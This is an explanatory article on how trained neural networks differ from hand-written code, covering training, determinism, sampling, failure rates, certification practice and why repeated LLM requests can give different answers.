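# What actually distinguishes neural network components from conventional code

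## What a trained neural network is and how it differs in origin from written code

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Neural networks recognise objects in camera images, transcribe speech and generate chatbot answers. Engineers choose the overall form of the function, and a procedure called training then adjusts the weights until the outputs agree well enough with a collection of examples. In conventional code, a programmer, or sometimes a code-generating tool, writes explicit instructions for what the computer should do in each case.

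Neural networks and conventional code run on the same computers, often inside the same product. The idea of a neural network is older than the programming languages now in use. According to *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed it in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt designed the first trainable version, the perceptron, in 1957.

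### One braking rule in two forms

Suppose a car has to decide whether to brake for an obstacle ahead. It receives two numbers, its own speed in metres per second and the distance to the obstacle in metres. The rule is: brake if distance is less than 2 times speed. In other words, the car brakes if it would reach the obstacle in under two seconds at its present speed. A programmer would write this as an if-statement:

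```
if distance < 2 * speed:
    brake()
```

A single artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, can carry out the same rule. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products, usually together with one more adjustable constant, the bias. With a weight of 2 on the speed, a weight of −1 on the distance and a bias of zero, the neuron computes

2 × speed − distance

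and the car brakes when the result is positive. At 20 m/s with the obstacle 30 m away, the if-statement compares 30 with 40 and brakes. The neuron computes 40 − 30 = 10, which is positive, so the car brakes here too. At 50 m the neuron gives −10 and neither version brakes. At exactly 40 m it gives zero, and again neither does. The two versions agree on every pair of inputs, because "distance < 2 × speed" and "2 × speed − distance > 0" are the same inequality with one term moved across.

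Most neurons put the sum through a fixed activation function before passing the result on. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so 10 stays 10 and −10 becomes 0. A function like ReLU makes it worthwhile to connect neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next.

The reason becomes clear if the car must also brake whenever the obstacle is closer than 5 m, whatever the car's speed. A second neuron can compute 5 − distance, and a third can add the two results and brake if the total is positive. At 1 m/s and 4 m from the obstacle, the original neuron gives 2 − 4 = −2 and the new one gives 5 − 4 = 1. Without ReLU, the total is −1 and the car wrongly fails to brake. With ReLU, the −2 becomes 0, the total is 1, and the car brakes. ReLU stops one neuron's negative result from cancelling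 another's positive result, so a network with enough neurons can represent rules with many separate cases.

Larger networks repeat this pattern. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, defines a neural network as a function from *n* input numbers to *m* output numbers, which the computer works out layer by layer. The braking neuron has *n* = 2 and *m* = 1. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the European aviation regulator and the avionics company Daedalean, gives a rough estimate for a more realistic case, a network that detects objects in 12-megapixel images six times a second. Such a network can have around 100 million weights and similar parameters, and can need some ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, each about as simple as the ones above.

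### How training finds the weights

In the example, somebody picked the 2 and the −1 by hand, but training finds such numbers from data. Supervised learning, the usual method, uses examples that each pair an input with the correct output, called the label. According to 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model more accurate. Many engineers say "loss" instead of "cost".

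The standard way to adjust the weights is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

The braking neuron is small enough to do this by hand. To keep the arithmetic short, hold the weight on distance at −1 and let training find only the weight on speed, *w*. Take one example, 20 m/s and 30 m, with the label 10. The loss is the squared difference between output and label:

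(20*w* − 30 − 10)² = (20*w* − 40)²

Its slope is 40 × (20*w* − 40). Starting from *w* = 1, where the slope is −800, each step subtracts one thousandth of the slope from *w*.

| Step | Weight on speed | Output at 20 m/s, 30 m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −10 (no braking) | 400 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 6 (brake) | 16 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 9.2 (brake) | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.992 | 9.84 (brake) | 0.0256 |

Each step removes four fifths of the remaining gap, and after ten steps the weight is 2 to six decimal places. For all practical purposes the function is now the one the programmer wrote. Only the way of obtaining it differs. The programmer put a 2 in the code because somebody had decided on a two-second margin, whereas the 2 in the neuron is there because it made the loss small. (With both weights free, this one example would not have settled them, since many pairs of weights give 10.)

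In a real network, the program has to find slopes for millions of weights at once. Cima and colleagues divide this into a forward pass, which computes the output from the input, and a backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers to get the slope for every weight. The weights normally start as random numbers, and Raschka notes in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that this is true of all the common software frameworks. People choose the number of layers, the activation function, how long to train and, most importantly, the data, but they do not choose the value of any particular weight.

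*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, car and rail industries, distinguishes three ways in which training can also fall short of the intended function. The optimisation may stop too early or in the wrong place. For example, a neuron left at 1.992 would start braking at 39.84 m instead of 40 m. The examples may be a poor sample of the situations the car will meet. Or the chosen form may be unable to express the target. A car's true braking distance grows with the square of its speed, and no choice of weights will make a single neuron that receives only speed and distance reproduce a square.

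### Inference, and models that keep changing

After training, engineers normally freeze the weights and install the network in a product. Running the finished network on an input is called inference. It uses only the forward pass, without computing a loss or changing any weights. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that if the code that runs the model is deterministic and learning has stopped, the model is a function from inputs to outputs, and the weights determine which function it is.

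Some systems continue to learn while in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* builds its approach around the distinction between "learned" AI, which is static once in operation, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The agency avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean an internet connection. Inspectors can examine a learned system before anyone uses it, but a learning system keeps changing, so they cannot approve each version and have to find a way to approve the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a matter for research.

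The discussion below is limited to frozen models, as is most of the safety literature. Engineers may collect data while a model is in service, train again and install the result, but this replaces one static model with another, as Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) point out in a NASA memorandum, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. A chatbot can also refer back to something from earlier in a conversation without changing its weights, because the surrounding program can supply the earlier text again as part of the input.

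### The conventional code in every learned component

A file containing the weights 2 and −1 cannot stop a car by itself. A program has to read the sensors, multiply the inputs by the weights, add up the results and operate the brake. In a large network, the program multiplies whole tables of numbers, called matrices. People write this program in the ordinary way. For this reason, Agogino and colleagues count the pre-processing routines that prepare the data and the post-processing routines that act on the results as part of a learned component. EASA also includes these routines and calls them "traditional" items.

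Hand-written pre-processing can fail like any other code. Suppose the car's speedometer reports kilometres per hour and the pre-processing is supposed to convert this to metres per second. At 72 km/h, which is 20 m/s, with an obstacle 100 m away, the neuron should compute 40 − 100 = −60, and the car should not brake. If a programmer forgets the conversion, the neuron computes 144 − 100 = 44 and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. Both weights are correct, and the fault is a unit error in the pre-processing code.

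Conventional code makes up an even larger share of a complete product. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes a transcription service in which speech recognition is the only learned part, surrounded by user accounts, payments, a database, processing queues and monitoring. Sometimes the surrounding code overrides the model. Kästner recounts that when YouTube's recommendation models promoted conspiracy videos, the company fixed the problem by adding hard-coded rules around the model rather than by improving the machine learning. Since "AI systems" are themselves partly conventional software, the contrast worth examining is between written instructions and weights.

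### Specifications, test sets and operating conditions

Judging whether either kind of component is correct requires a specification, which states what the output should be for each permitted input, independently of the implementation. "Brake if distance is less than 2 times speed" is a specification, and both the if-statement and the neuron meet it. Certification of safety-critical systems depends on specifications. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) describes the principle as first making sure that the specification is correct and then that the implementation satisfies it.

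Kästner uses two functions to illustrate the difficulty of specification. One computes tax deductions, and its description can cite the relevant part of the US tax code. The other takes an audio file and returns the text spoken in it. Everyone understands the second description, but it doesn't specify which transcript is correct for a recording of mumbling, or how many errors are acceptable. Kästner thinks people use machine learning precisely because they do not know how to specify and write such functions. He adds that complete, formal specifications are rare for ordinary software too.

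When a neural network has no specification, or only an incomplete one, developers measure how well the finished model does on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The result is a score, such as 98% correct.

Any such result holds only under certain conditions. A component's operational design domain is the stated range of conditions under which it is meant to work. For the braking rule, this might be dry roads, speeds up to 40 m/s and a working distance sensor. Ice would lie outside the domain for any version of the rule, because two seconds may be far too little on ice.

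### The popular claim and four other candidates

People often say that machine learning differs from ordinary software because it is not deterministic. Mike Loukides says this in O'Reilly's *Machine learning requires a fundamentally different deployment approach*, and adds that training data, not code, determines the behaviour. Delseny and colleagues name the same two differences, describing learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" (dependent on chance) and classical solutions as essentially deterministic. The programmer Martin Fowler makes the point about large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, he recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs each time, and observes that storing a prompt does not guarantee the same consistency.

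These writers use "deterministic" in different senses. AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* defines it to mean that a function which shares no state with other functions must always return the same value for the same input, and the frozen braking neuron does that. The FAA's roadmap contains both usages. It describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic", and some pages later it calls for testing tools that suit "the stochastic nature of AI".

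The literature repeatedly cites four other differences, sometimes alongside the claim about determinism and sometimes instead of it. The first is generalisation. A network produces outputs for inputs that were not in its training data, and nobody specified what those outputs should be. EASA's 2024 guidance lists confidence in this behaviour among the main challenges. The second is the size and openness of the input space. The braking neuron takes two numbers, while a 12-megapixel colour image consists of some 36 million and can show anything that passes in front of the camera.

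Another proposed difference is brittleness, the tendency of a component to fail when conditions change. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality. The last proposed difference is the lack of design intent that a human can read. The FAA argues that in traditional engineering, a designer can derive each low-level requirement from the one above it and explain the step. When the implementation is "learned, rather than designed", those links are broken, and the lowest level may consist of thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a requirement.

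## In what senses a trained network is deterministic or probabilistic

Regulators and engineers describe the same kind of frozen network in terms that seem to contradict each other. The FAA's roadmap contains both "deterministic" and "stochastic", and the FAA also calls a machine-learned model "just a mathematical function" and its implementation "entirely traditional". EASA gives "stochastic origin" as one reason people struggle to understand how machine learning applications behave. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call the outputs probabilistic and, in the next sentence, "neither random nor unpredictable".

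Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars since the 1990s, argues that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous (reported in Shaw's 2026 keynote to a software engineering conference, *Correctness, confidence, and context*). The V-model is a standard picture of how engineers develop a safety-critical system. They work down one arm of the V from the system's requirements to more specific ones, checking each level against the one above. Then they work up the other arm, testing the finished parts and putting them together.

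Whether Koopman is right depends on what "probabilistic" means. People use it, along with "stochastic" and "nondeterministic", for at least six different claims.

| Claim | Does it hold for a frozen network? |
|---|---|
| The output varies from run to run | No, if the complete input and starting state are the same |
| A deliberate random draw picks the output | Usually true of chatbots, but a separate program makes the draw |
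| The output is a probability | People often read it as one, but the number itself is fixed |
| Chance played a part in training | Yes, before the weights were frozen |
| Claims about performance are statistical | Usually, because of the inputs and the available evidence |
| People cannot foresee the behaviour | Often, for large networks and for much conventional code |

### Identical inputs and similar inputs

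Pai (2025) states in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a NASA paper on aircraft components, that once a trained model has stopped learning, it will always give the same response to the same input. Ten years from now, the braking neuron will still compute 10 when given 20 m/s and 30 m. A network with 100 million weights does many more multiplications and additions, but they are no more random than the neuron's.

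Two inputs that look identical to a person often differ. A camera pointed at a parked car does not deliver exactly the same image twice, because sensor noise changes some of the pixel values. A detector may therefore find the car in one frame and miss it in the next. If an engineer saves both frames and runs them again on the same equipment, the network will find the car in the first and miss it in the second every time, even though its behavior might have looked random at first.

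Bezzecchi and colleagues go further than Pai and say that a model responds consistently to *similar* inputs. Determinism doesn't guarantee this, because a function can give the same output every time for the same image and still give very different outputs for two images that no person could tell apart. How often networks do this has to be measured experimentally.

The starting state includes the computer and its software. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers usually train a network on powerful machines and then install it on small onboard ones, and that differences between the machines can cause subtle discrepancies. EASA therefore wants manufacturers to document how they convert the model for the onboard machine and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour. The network can produce repeatable outputs on each machine even if the outputs differ slightly between the two.

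Conventional code isn't always repeatable either. If two parts of a program run at the same time and both write to the same variable, the result can depend on which one writes first. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022), an analysis for lawyers, calls a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if people can also reason about the outcomes using probability theory. A race between two parts of a program is often non-deterministic without being stochastic, because nobody knows how likely each outcome is.

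### A language model and its sampler

The most familiar reason for calling AI nondeterministic is that chatbots often answer the same question differently the second time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains much of this variation by distinguishing the network from the program that picks the words.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network takes the context, meaning all the text so far, and calculates a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the context is "The light turned red, so the car" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

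| Token | Score | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| slowed | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| turned | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

No step so far involves a random draw. The weights are fixed, so the same context produces the same scores and probabilities.

A piece of conventional code called the sampler then chooses the token. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. "Stopped" gets 0 to 0.67, "slowed" gets 0.67 to 0.91 and "turned" gets the rest. The sampler then draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose segment contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. Python's standard generator gives these first five draws for the seeds 42 and 1. Each draw represents a separate request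 for the model to continue the same sentence.

| Seed | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.64 stopped | 0.03 stopped | 0.28 stopped | 0.22 stopped | 0.74 slowed |
| 1 | 0.13 stopped | 0.85 slowed | 0.76 slowed | 0.26 stopped | 0.50 stopped |

Within a row, the same context gets different continuations. But anyone who sets the seed to 42 and starts again will get the same row. Hydari and Iqbal write this as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

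Y = D(P(· | context), R)

P(· | context) is the list of probabilities the network computes for that context, R is the state of the random number generator, D is the decoding procedure that picks tokens, and Y is the resulting text. Y varies if R is left open, but it is fixed once R, the weights, the context, D and the numerical environment are all fixed. On shared servers, P can shift slightly between identical requests, for numerical reasons covered in the next section. Hydari and Iqbal compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which conventional programs use random draws to estimate quantities such as the risk of a financial loss. The method is probabilistic, but anyone can reproduce a particular run from its seed.

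Developers can also avoid the random draw by using greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token, here "stopped". When the program does sample, a setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "stopped" rises to 0.87. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 0.51. The weights are the same in every case. Because the same model can run with or without random draws, Hydari and Iqbal consider it imprecise to call such a model inherently stochastic. They add that greedy decoding is not necessarily better, because it can produce repetitive text.

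Random sampling can matter a great deal when a program acts on the generated text. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example of a customer support system, the model assigns a probability of 0.637 to looking up the customer's order, 0.202 to passing the case to a person, 0.142 to asking for clarification and 0.019 to denying the request. With greedy decoding, the system would always look up the order. With sampling, it would refuse about one customer in 50, and every later step in those cases would start from that refusal.

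*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) takes the opposite view, that language models are fundamentally stochastic and deterministic inference is an engineering objective people impose on them. This is true of the network and sampler together, which is what most users use, but it is wrong about the network alone because calculating P involves no random draw.

Its practical warning holds on either view. If engineers test the support system only with greedy decoding, they will never see a refusal, however many times they repeat the test. They could find the refusal by reading the probabilities directly, but only for short outputs. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of 20 tokens, so for longer texts testers have to draw samples and count the refusals. *Stochastic CHAOS* accepts deterministic runs as a diagnostic tool but objects to making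 them the norm.

### Outputs that people read as probabilities

Many networks without a sampler still produce numbers between 0 and 1. An object detector might label part of an image "pedestrian, 0.88". The braking neuron can produce a similar number by applying the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), which maps any score *s* to a number between 0 and 1. At 20 m/s and 38 m, the score is 40 − 38 = 2, and the function gives 0.88.

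The car's behaviour is still deterministic. A score of zero becomes exactly 0.5, so a program that brakes whenever the number is above 0.5 brakes in the same situations as one that brakes whenever the score is above zero. The same input also produces 0.88 every time.

Whether 0.88 is a good estimate is a separate question. Engineers can test this by collecting all the cases in which a detector's output was close to 0.88 and counting how many contained a pedestrian. If about 88% did, the detector is well calibrated. The braking neuron's output has no such meaning, because the rule leaves no doubt about whether to brake at 38 m. Conventional programs can also output probabilities without being nondeterministic. For example, a weather service can calculate a 70% chance of rain with hand-written equations.

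### Networks that do draw random numbers, and models that change

Some networks use random draws while they run. Dropout, for example, is a training technique that sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random. Hydari and Iqbal note that engineers normally switch it off for inference. Some deliberately leave it on and run the network several times on the same input, because widely scattered answers can be a sign that the network is unreliable on that input. Dropout can also be left on by mistake, and then the network's output will vary from run to run even without a sampler.

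Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are a more common case. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains, and some versions add a little fresh noise along the way. The same request therefore gives a different picture each time. As with the language model, the random numbers come from a generator with a seed, so using the same seed and keeping the rest of the setup the same gives the same picture.

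A model that keeps training while in use can respond differently to the same input without any random draw, because its weights are part of the starting state and they change. Suppose the braking neuron's weight on speed is 2 on Monday and further training in the car has moved it to 1.9 by Friday. At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 39 m, the car brakes on Monday (40 − 39 = 1) but not on Friday (38 − 39 = −1). A conventional program that stores data between runs can do the same thing, for example a thermostat that records its owner's habits.

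### Chance during training

EASA's phrase "stochastic origin" is accurate if it refers to training. The training program draws the starting weights at random and usually shuffles the examples, and dropout adds more random draws. Training can also vary in ways nobody intended. According to *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, the widely used software library PyTorch chooses how to run the code fastest during training, and these choices can change the result even though they are not random draws.

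All of this randomness occurs before anyone uses the network. Two training runs can produce different networks, but each is a fixed function once its weights are frozen, just as a randomly generated password stays the same after it is created.

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* also argues more broadly that machine learning is fundamentally stochastic because it is grounded in probability and statistics. That conclusion doesn't follow. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is also statistics, but it involves no random draws, and the fitted line always gives the same prediction for the same input.

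### How a fixed function gets a failure rate

If a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, it may seem odd to say that it fails 2% of the time. Pai explains how both can be true. Some inputs lead to a wrong output and the others do not. Call the set of inputs with wrong outputs W. When an input X arrives from the outside world, the component fails if X happens to be in W, so

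failure rate = P(X in W)

To calculate it, add up the probabilities of all the inputs in W. The randomness is in which inputs turn up.

For example, after one training step the braking neuron's weight on speed was 1.8 instead of 2, so at 20 m/s it brakes for obstacles closer than 36 m, while the rule requires braking below 40 m. At that speed, W consists of the distances from 36 m up to 40 m. If obstacles are equally likely to appear at any distance up to 100 m, the neuron is wrong in 4% of cases. In denser traffic, where they are equally likely to appear at any distance up to 50 m, it is wrong in 8% of cases. The failure rate doubles, although the weights and W are the same.

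Now suppose that a programmer makes a typing error in the conventional version:

```
if distance < 1.8 * speed:
    brake()
```

This program has the same W as the neuron and the same failure rates of 4% and 8%, so a failure rate is not evidence that a component is stochastic or learned.

Shaw retells a case of this kind from the 1980s, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant settings in the software, such as the position of the valve that let in the catalyst. When a fault occurred just after the program had opened the valve, the program left it open, and the reactor overheated. The same thing would have happened every time a fault came at that moment. If faults occurred, say,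 once a year and the valve was open 1% of the time, the reactor would overheat this way about once a century, even though the program is deterministic.

Safety engineers call such failures systematic. They come from a design mistake and happen again whenever the same conditions occur. Random failures come from physical causes such as wear or radiation, so a part can work today and fail tomorrow under the same conditions. Pai classifies the errors of a frozen network as systematic, like those of conventional code.

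The distinction affects which precautions work. In an interview on episode *514* of the podcast Embedded, Koopman described the common practice of running two processors and comparing their results, so that a mismatch reveals a fault in one of them. This works when radiation flips a bit in one processor. But if both processors run the same frozen network and the input is in W, both will give the same wrong answer and the comparison will miss the error. It would also miss the error if both processors ran the mistyped if-statement.

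Aviation has traditionally set numerical failure limits only for hardware. For example, a failure that slightly increases the pilots' workload is allowed to occur on average once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai notes that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Instead, manufacturers must find and correct mistakes through careful development, with more rigour where a failure would have worse effects. Pai expects regulators to ask for both numerical limits and careful development from learned components, which would be a change in practice. Developers routinely release a network knowing that it gets some share of inputs wrong, so it makes sense to ask how large a share is acceptable.

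Pai works this out for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft is approaching a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis limits the learned component to 2 failures in 10,000 flights. The component has 12 successive images in which to find a sign, and it confirms the sign if it has detected it in enough of them. The errors are systematic, so the images are not 12 independent chances. If glare from the sun puts one image in W, the next image, taken a moment later in the same glare, is probably in W as well. A network that misses a sign in 10% of images would therefore miss all 12 more often than the once in a trillion times that independence would imply.

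### Behaviour that nobody foresees

When people call a network unpredictable, they may mean only that they cannot tell what it will do, which can be true of a fully deterministic system. The pseudo-random number generator in the earlier example is a short, fixed algorithm, but without running it, hardly anyone could tell from the seed 42 that the fifth draw would be 0.74.

Large networks are often hard to predict. The FAA warns that engineers who list the ways a system could fail may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour of a learned component, and it wants research into the kinds of unexpected behaviour that occur. Koopman and Wagner (2016) argue in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that intuition is a poor guide partly because what seems "almost the same" to people may not be almost the same for a machine-learned component. If a moderately rare case is missing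 from the training data, the system may do something its developers did not expect.

Bezzecchi and colleagues are right that outputs are not unpredictable, in the sense that engineers can run the frozen network on any given input and know what it will do with that input in future. They usually cannot work out the output by reading the weights. Large conventional programs also surprise the people who wrote them, but somebody can at least read the instructions afterwards and find the line responsible.

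### The evidence for correctness, and Koopman's argument

The best case for the word "probabilistic" concerns what engineers can know about a network. Shaw argues that the results of generative AI are statistical predictions, and that this limits assurances about them to probabilistic statements. She borrows a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, "probably approximately correct", which has a precise meaning in learning theory:

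P(failure rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

"Approximately" means that the failure rate is at most a small number ε, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the claim is that training has at least a 95% chance of producing a network that fails on at most 2% of inputs. The other 5% allows for an unlucky choice of examples that doesn't represent the inputs well.

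A network's test score is repeatable on the same images but can vary from one set of images to another. Suppose a network gets 980 out of 1,000 test images right. Running it again on the same images will give 980 again, because the network is deterministic. A fresh set of 1,000 images might give 973 or 986, and the usual statistical formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 97.1% to 98.9% for the true success rate. That interval applies only if the images in use resemble those in the test.

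An engineer can show that W is empty for the correct if-statement without sampling any inputs, because the condition in the code is the same as the condition in the specification. This is much stronger evidence than sampling provides, and the difference remains when every random draw has been removed.

Whether a component can be proved correct or only tested depends in large part on its size and on whether its task can be specified, so this division does not exactly match the one between networks and conventional code. A line of algebra was enough to show that the finished braking neuron follows its rule for every input. A speech recogniser written entirely by hand would still have no complete specification to compare it with, so its developers would have to report a test score.

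Shaw thinks that full formal proof of conventional software is usually impractical, and that engineers mostly work until the result is good enough. She proposes that they record each claim about a component along with its source and how much they trust it. In her example, a component must respond within 10 milliseconds in 90% of cases, and a benchmark has measured its response time at 8 ± 2 milliseconds. Claims about conventional software can be statistical too, and Shaw wants AI to be treated the same way.

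Koopman's statements support this reading of "probabilistic". In the Embedded interview, he said that all machine learning is statistical and immediately turned to failure rates. He said 99% is great for machine learning, but life-critical uses need "six more nines". That would be 99.999999%, or one failure in 100 million instead of one in 100. These figures measure how often a component is wrong, which is P(X in W), not whether it gives the same output each time for the same input. In the abstract of a talk on his book *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman writes of a "huge disruption" to traditional safety approaches, without attributing it to randomness.

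In earlier work, he and Wagner identified a different problem with the V-model. Their slides show the V with question marks, under the heading "Where Are the Requirements for Machine Learning?" The V-model needs a specification at each level so that engineers can check the next level against it. For a network that recognises pedestrians, engineers have training images instead of the usual detailed requirements.

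Two examples suggest that missing requirements, more than probability, make a trained network hard to fit into the V-model. A frozen pedestrian detector is deterministic but still has no detailed requirements, so removing randomness does not make it fit. A program that rolls a die for a board game is stochastic, yet it fits the V-model easily. Its specification is that each number from 1 to 6 comes up with probability one sixth, and a programmer can write code to meet that requirement and check the code against it.

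Some still think the V-model can be adapted to learned components. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) say that it is reaching its limits for automated vehicles, and they propose an extension for data-driven, iterative development. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how each phase of the V-model would work for a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA adds a second V below the first, making a W. The upper V still covers the design and verification of the system, and the lower one covers managing the data and training and validating the model.

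## Measurements of repeated runs: why the same request can get different answers

On many services, a language model's answers to the same request vary even when users set the temperature to 0. This setting selects greedy decoding, which involves no random draw and so should give the same answer every time.

The best-known measurement is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, with the temperature set to 0 and each answer 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times.

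All the answers started with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". More differences appeared later.

The lab then replaced some of the server's arithmetic routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order. This time all 1,000 answers were identical. The weights and the request had not changed, so the variation must have come from the order of addition.

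### Why the order of addition matters

In ordinary arithmetic, the order of addition makes no difference to the total, but on a computer it can. The lab gives this example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

Computers usually store such numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits, about 16 in the common 64-bit version. Writing out 1e20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1, and subtracting 1e20 gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

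Rounding errors are usually far smaller than this, but they are very common. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the correct total of zero.

Parallel processing doesn't normally cause the changes in the order of addition, although many engineers blamed it. Language models usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order could be different on every run. Some GPU routines do work this way, but language models don't normally need them to generate text. When the lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was exactly the same every time.

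### From a busy server to a different word

The order of addition changes because the number of requests changes. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as a batch, which is much more efficient than processing them one by one. A large batch provides enough work for each core to calculate a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the routine may split each sum between several cores and then add up their partial results.

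A made-up example shows how this can change a word. Suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits, and the score for "Queens" is the sum of eight numbers: 1.00 and seven copies of 0.004. The score for the competing word, "New", is always 1.01.

| Server | How the routine adds | Score for "Queens" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | One core adds all eight numbers in turn | 1.00 | New |
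| Quiet | Two cores add four numbers each, then combine | 1.02 | Queens |

On the busy server, the core adds 0.004 to 1.00 and gets 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00. It does this seven times, so the total stays at 1.00. On the quiet server, the first core also ends up with 1.00, but the second adds four copies of 0.004 and gets 0.016. The combined total is 1.016, which rounds to 1.02.

Each token the model chooses becomes part of the context for the next one, so a single different token can change the rest of the text.

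The server lacks batch invariance, meaning that an answer can depend on which other requests the server processes with it. The server as a whole can still be deterministic, giving the same answers if it receives exactly the same requests in the same batches. But a user who repeats a question repeats only part of the server's input and can't know what other users are sending.

### How often rounding changes a token

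In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities a model assigns to words vary between runs. They ran each prompt 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen prompts, using four models and four types of chip. For about 90% of the recorded probabilities, the highest and lowest values in the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart. For roughly 1%, the gap reached 5%. Larger batches produced more variation.

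The large shifts were in token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding changed the underlying scores by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but softmax is much more sensitive to such changes when probabilities are far from 0 and 1. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is the logistic function of its score minus the other's. Increasing that difference by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but raises 0.99 only to 0.991. With greedy decoding, the chosen token changes only if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

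Random sampling with a fixed seed can also give different answers, because rounding can shift the boundary between the number ranges assigned to two tokens. If the random number drawn is very close to that boundary, the shift can change which token is selected.

Near-ties are uncommon, but a long answer has many chances to include one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then sent them again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs matched for very few tokens, if any, before differing again.

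*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out many steps of reasoning before they answer. A rounding difference in an early step can change the later steps and the final answer. Changing the number or version of GPUs can have the same effect as changing batch size.

### Mixture-of-experts models

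Near-ties can also matter in mixture-of-experts models, a design many large models use. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one processes the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) points out that this can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large change in the output.

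*MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) reports observing this during training. Xin trained small mixture-of-experts models from the same starting weights on the same data, but divided the work between processes in different ways, which changed the order of addition.

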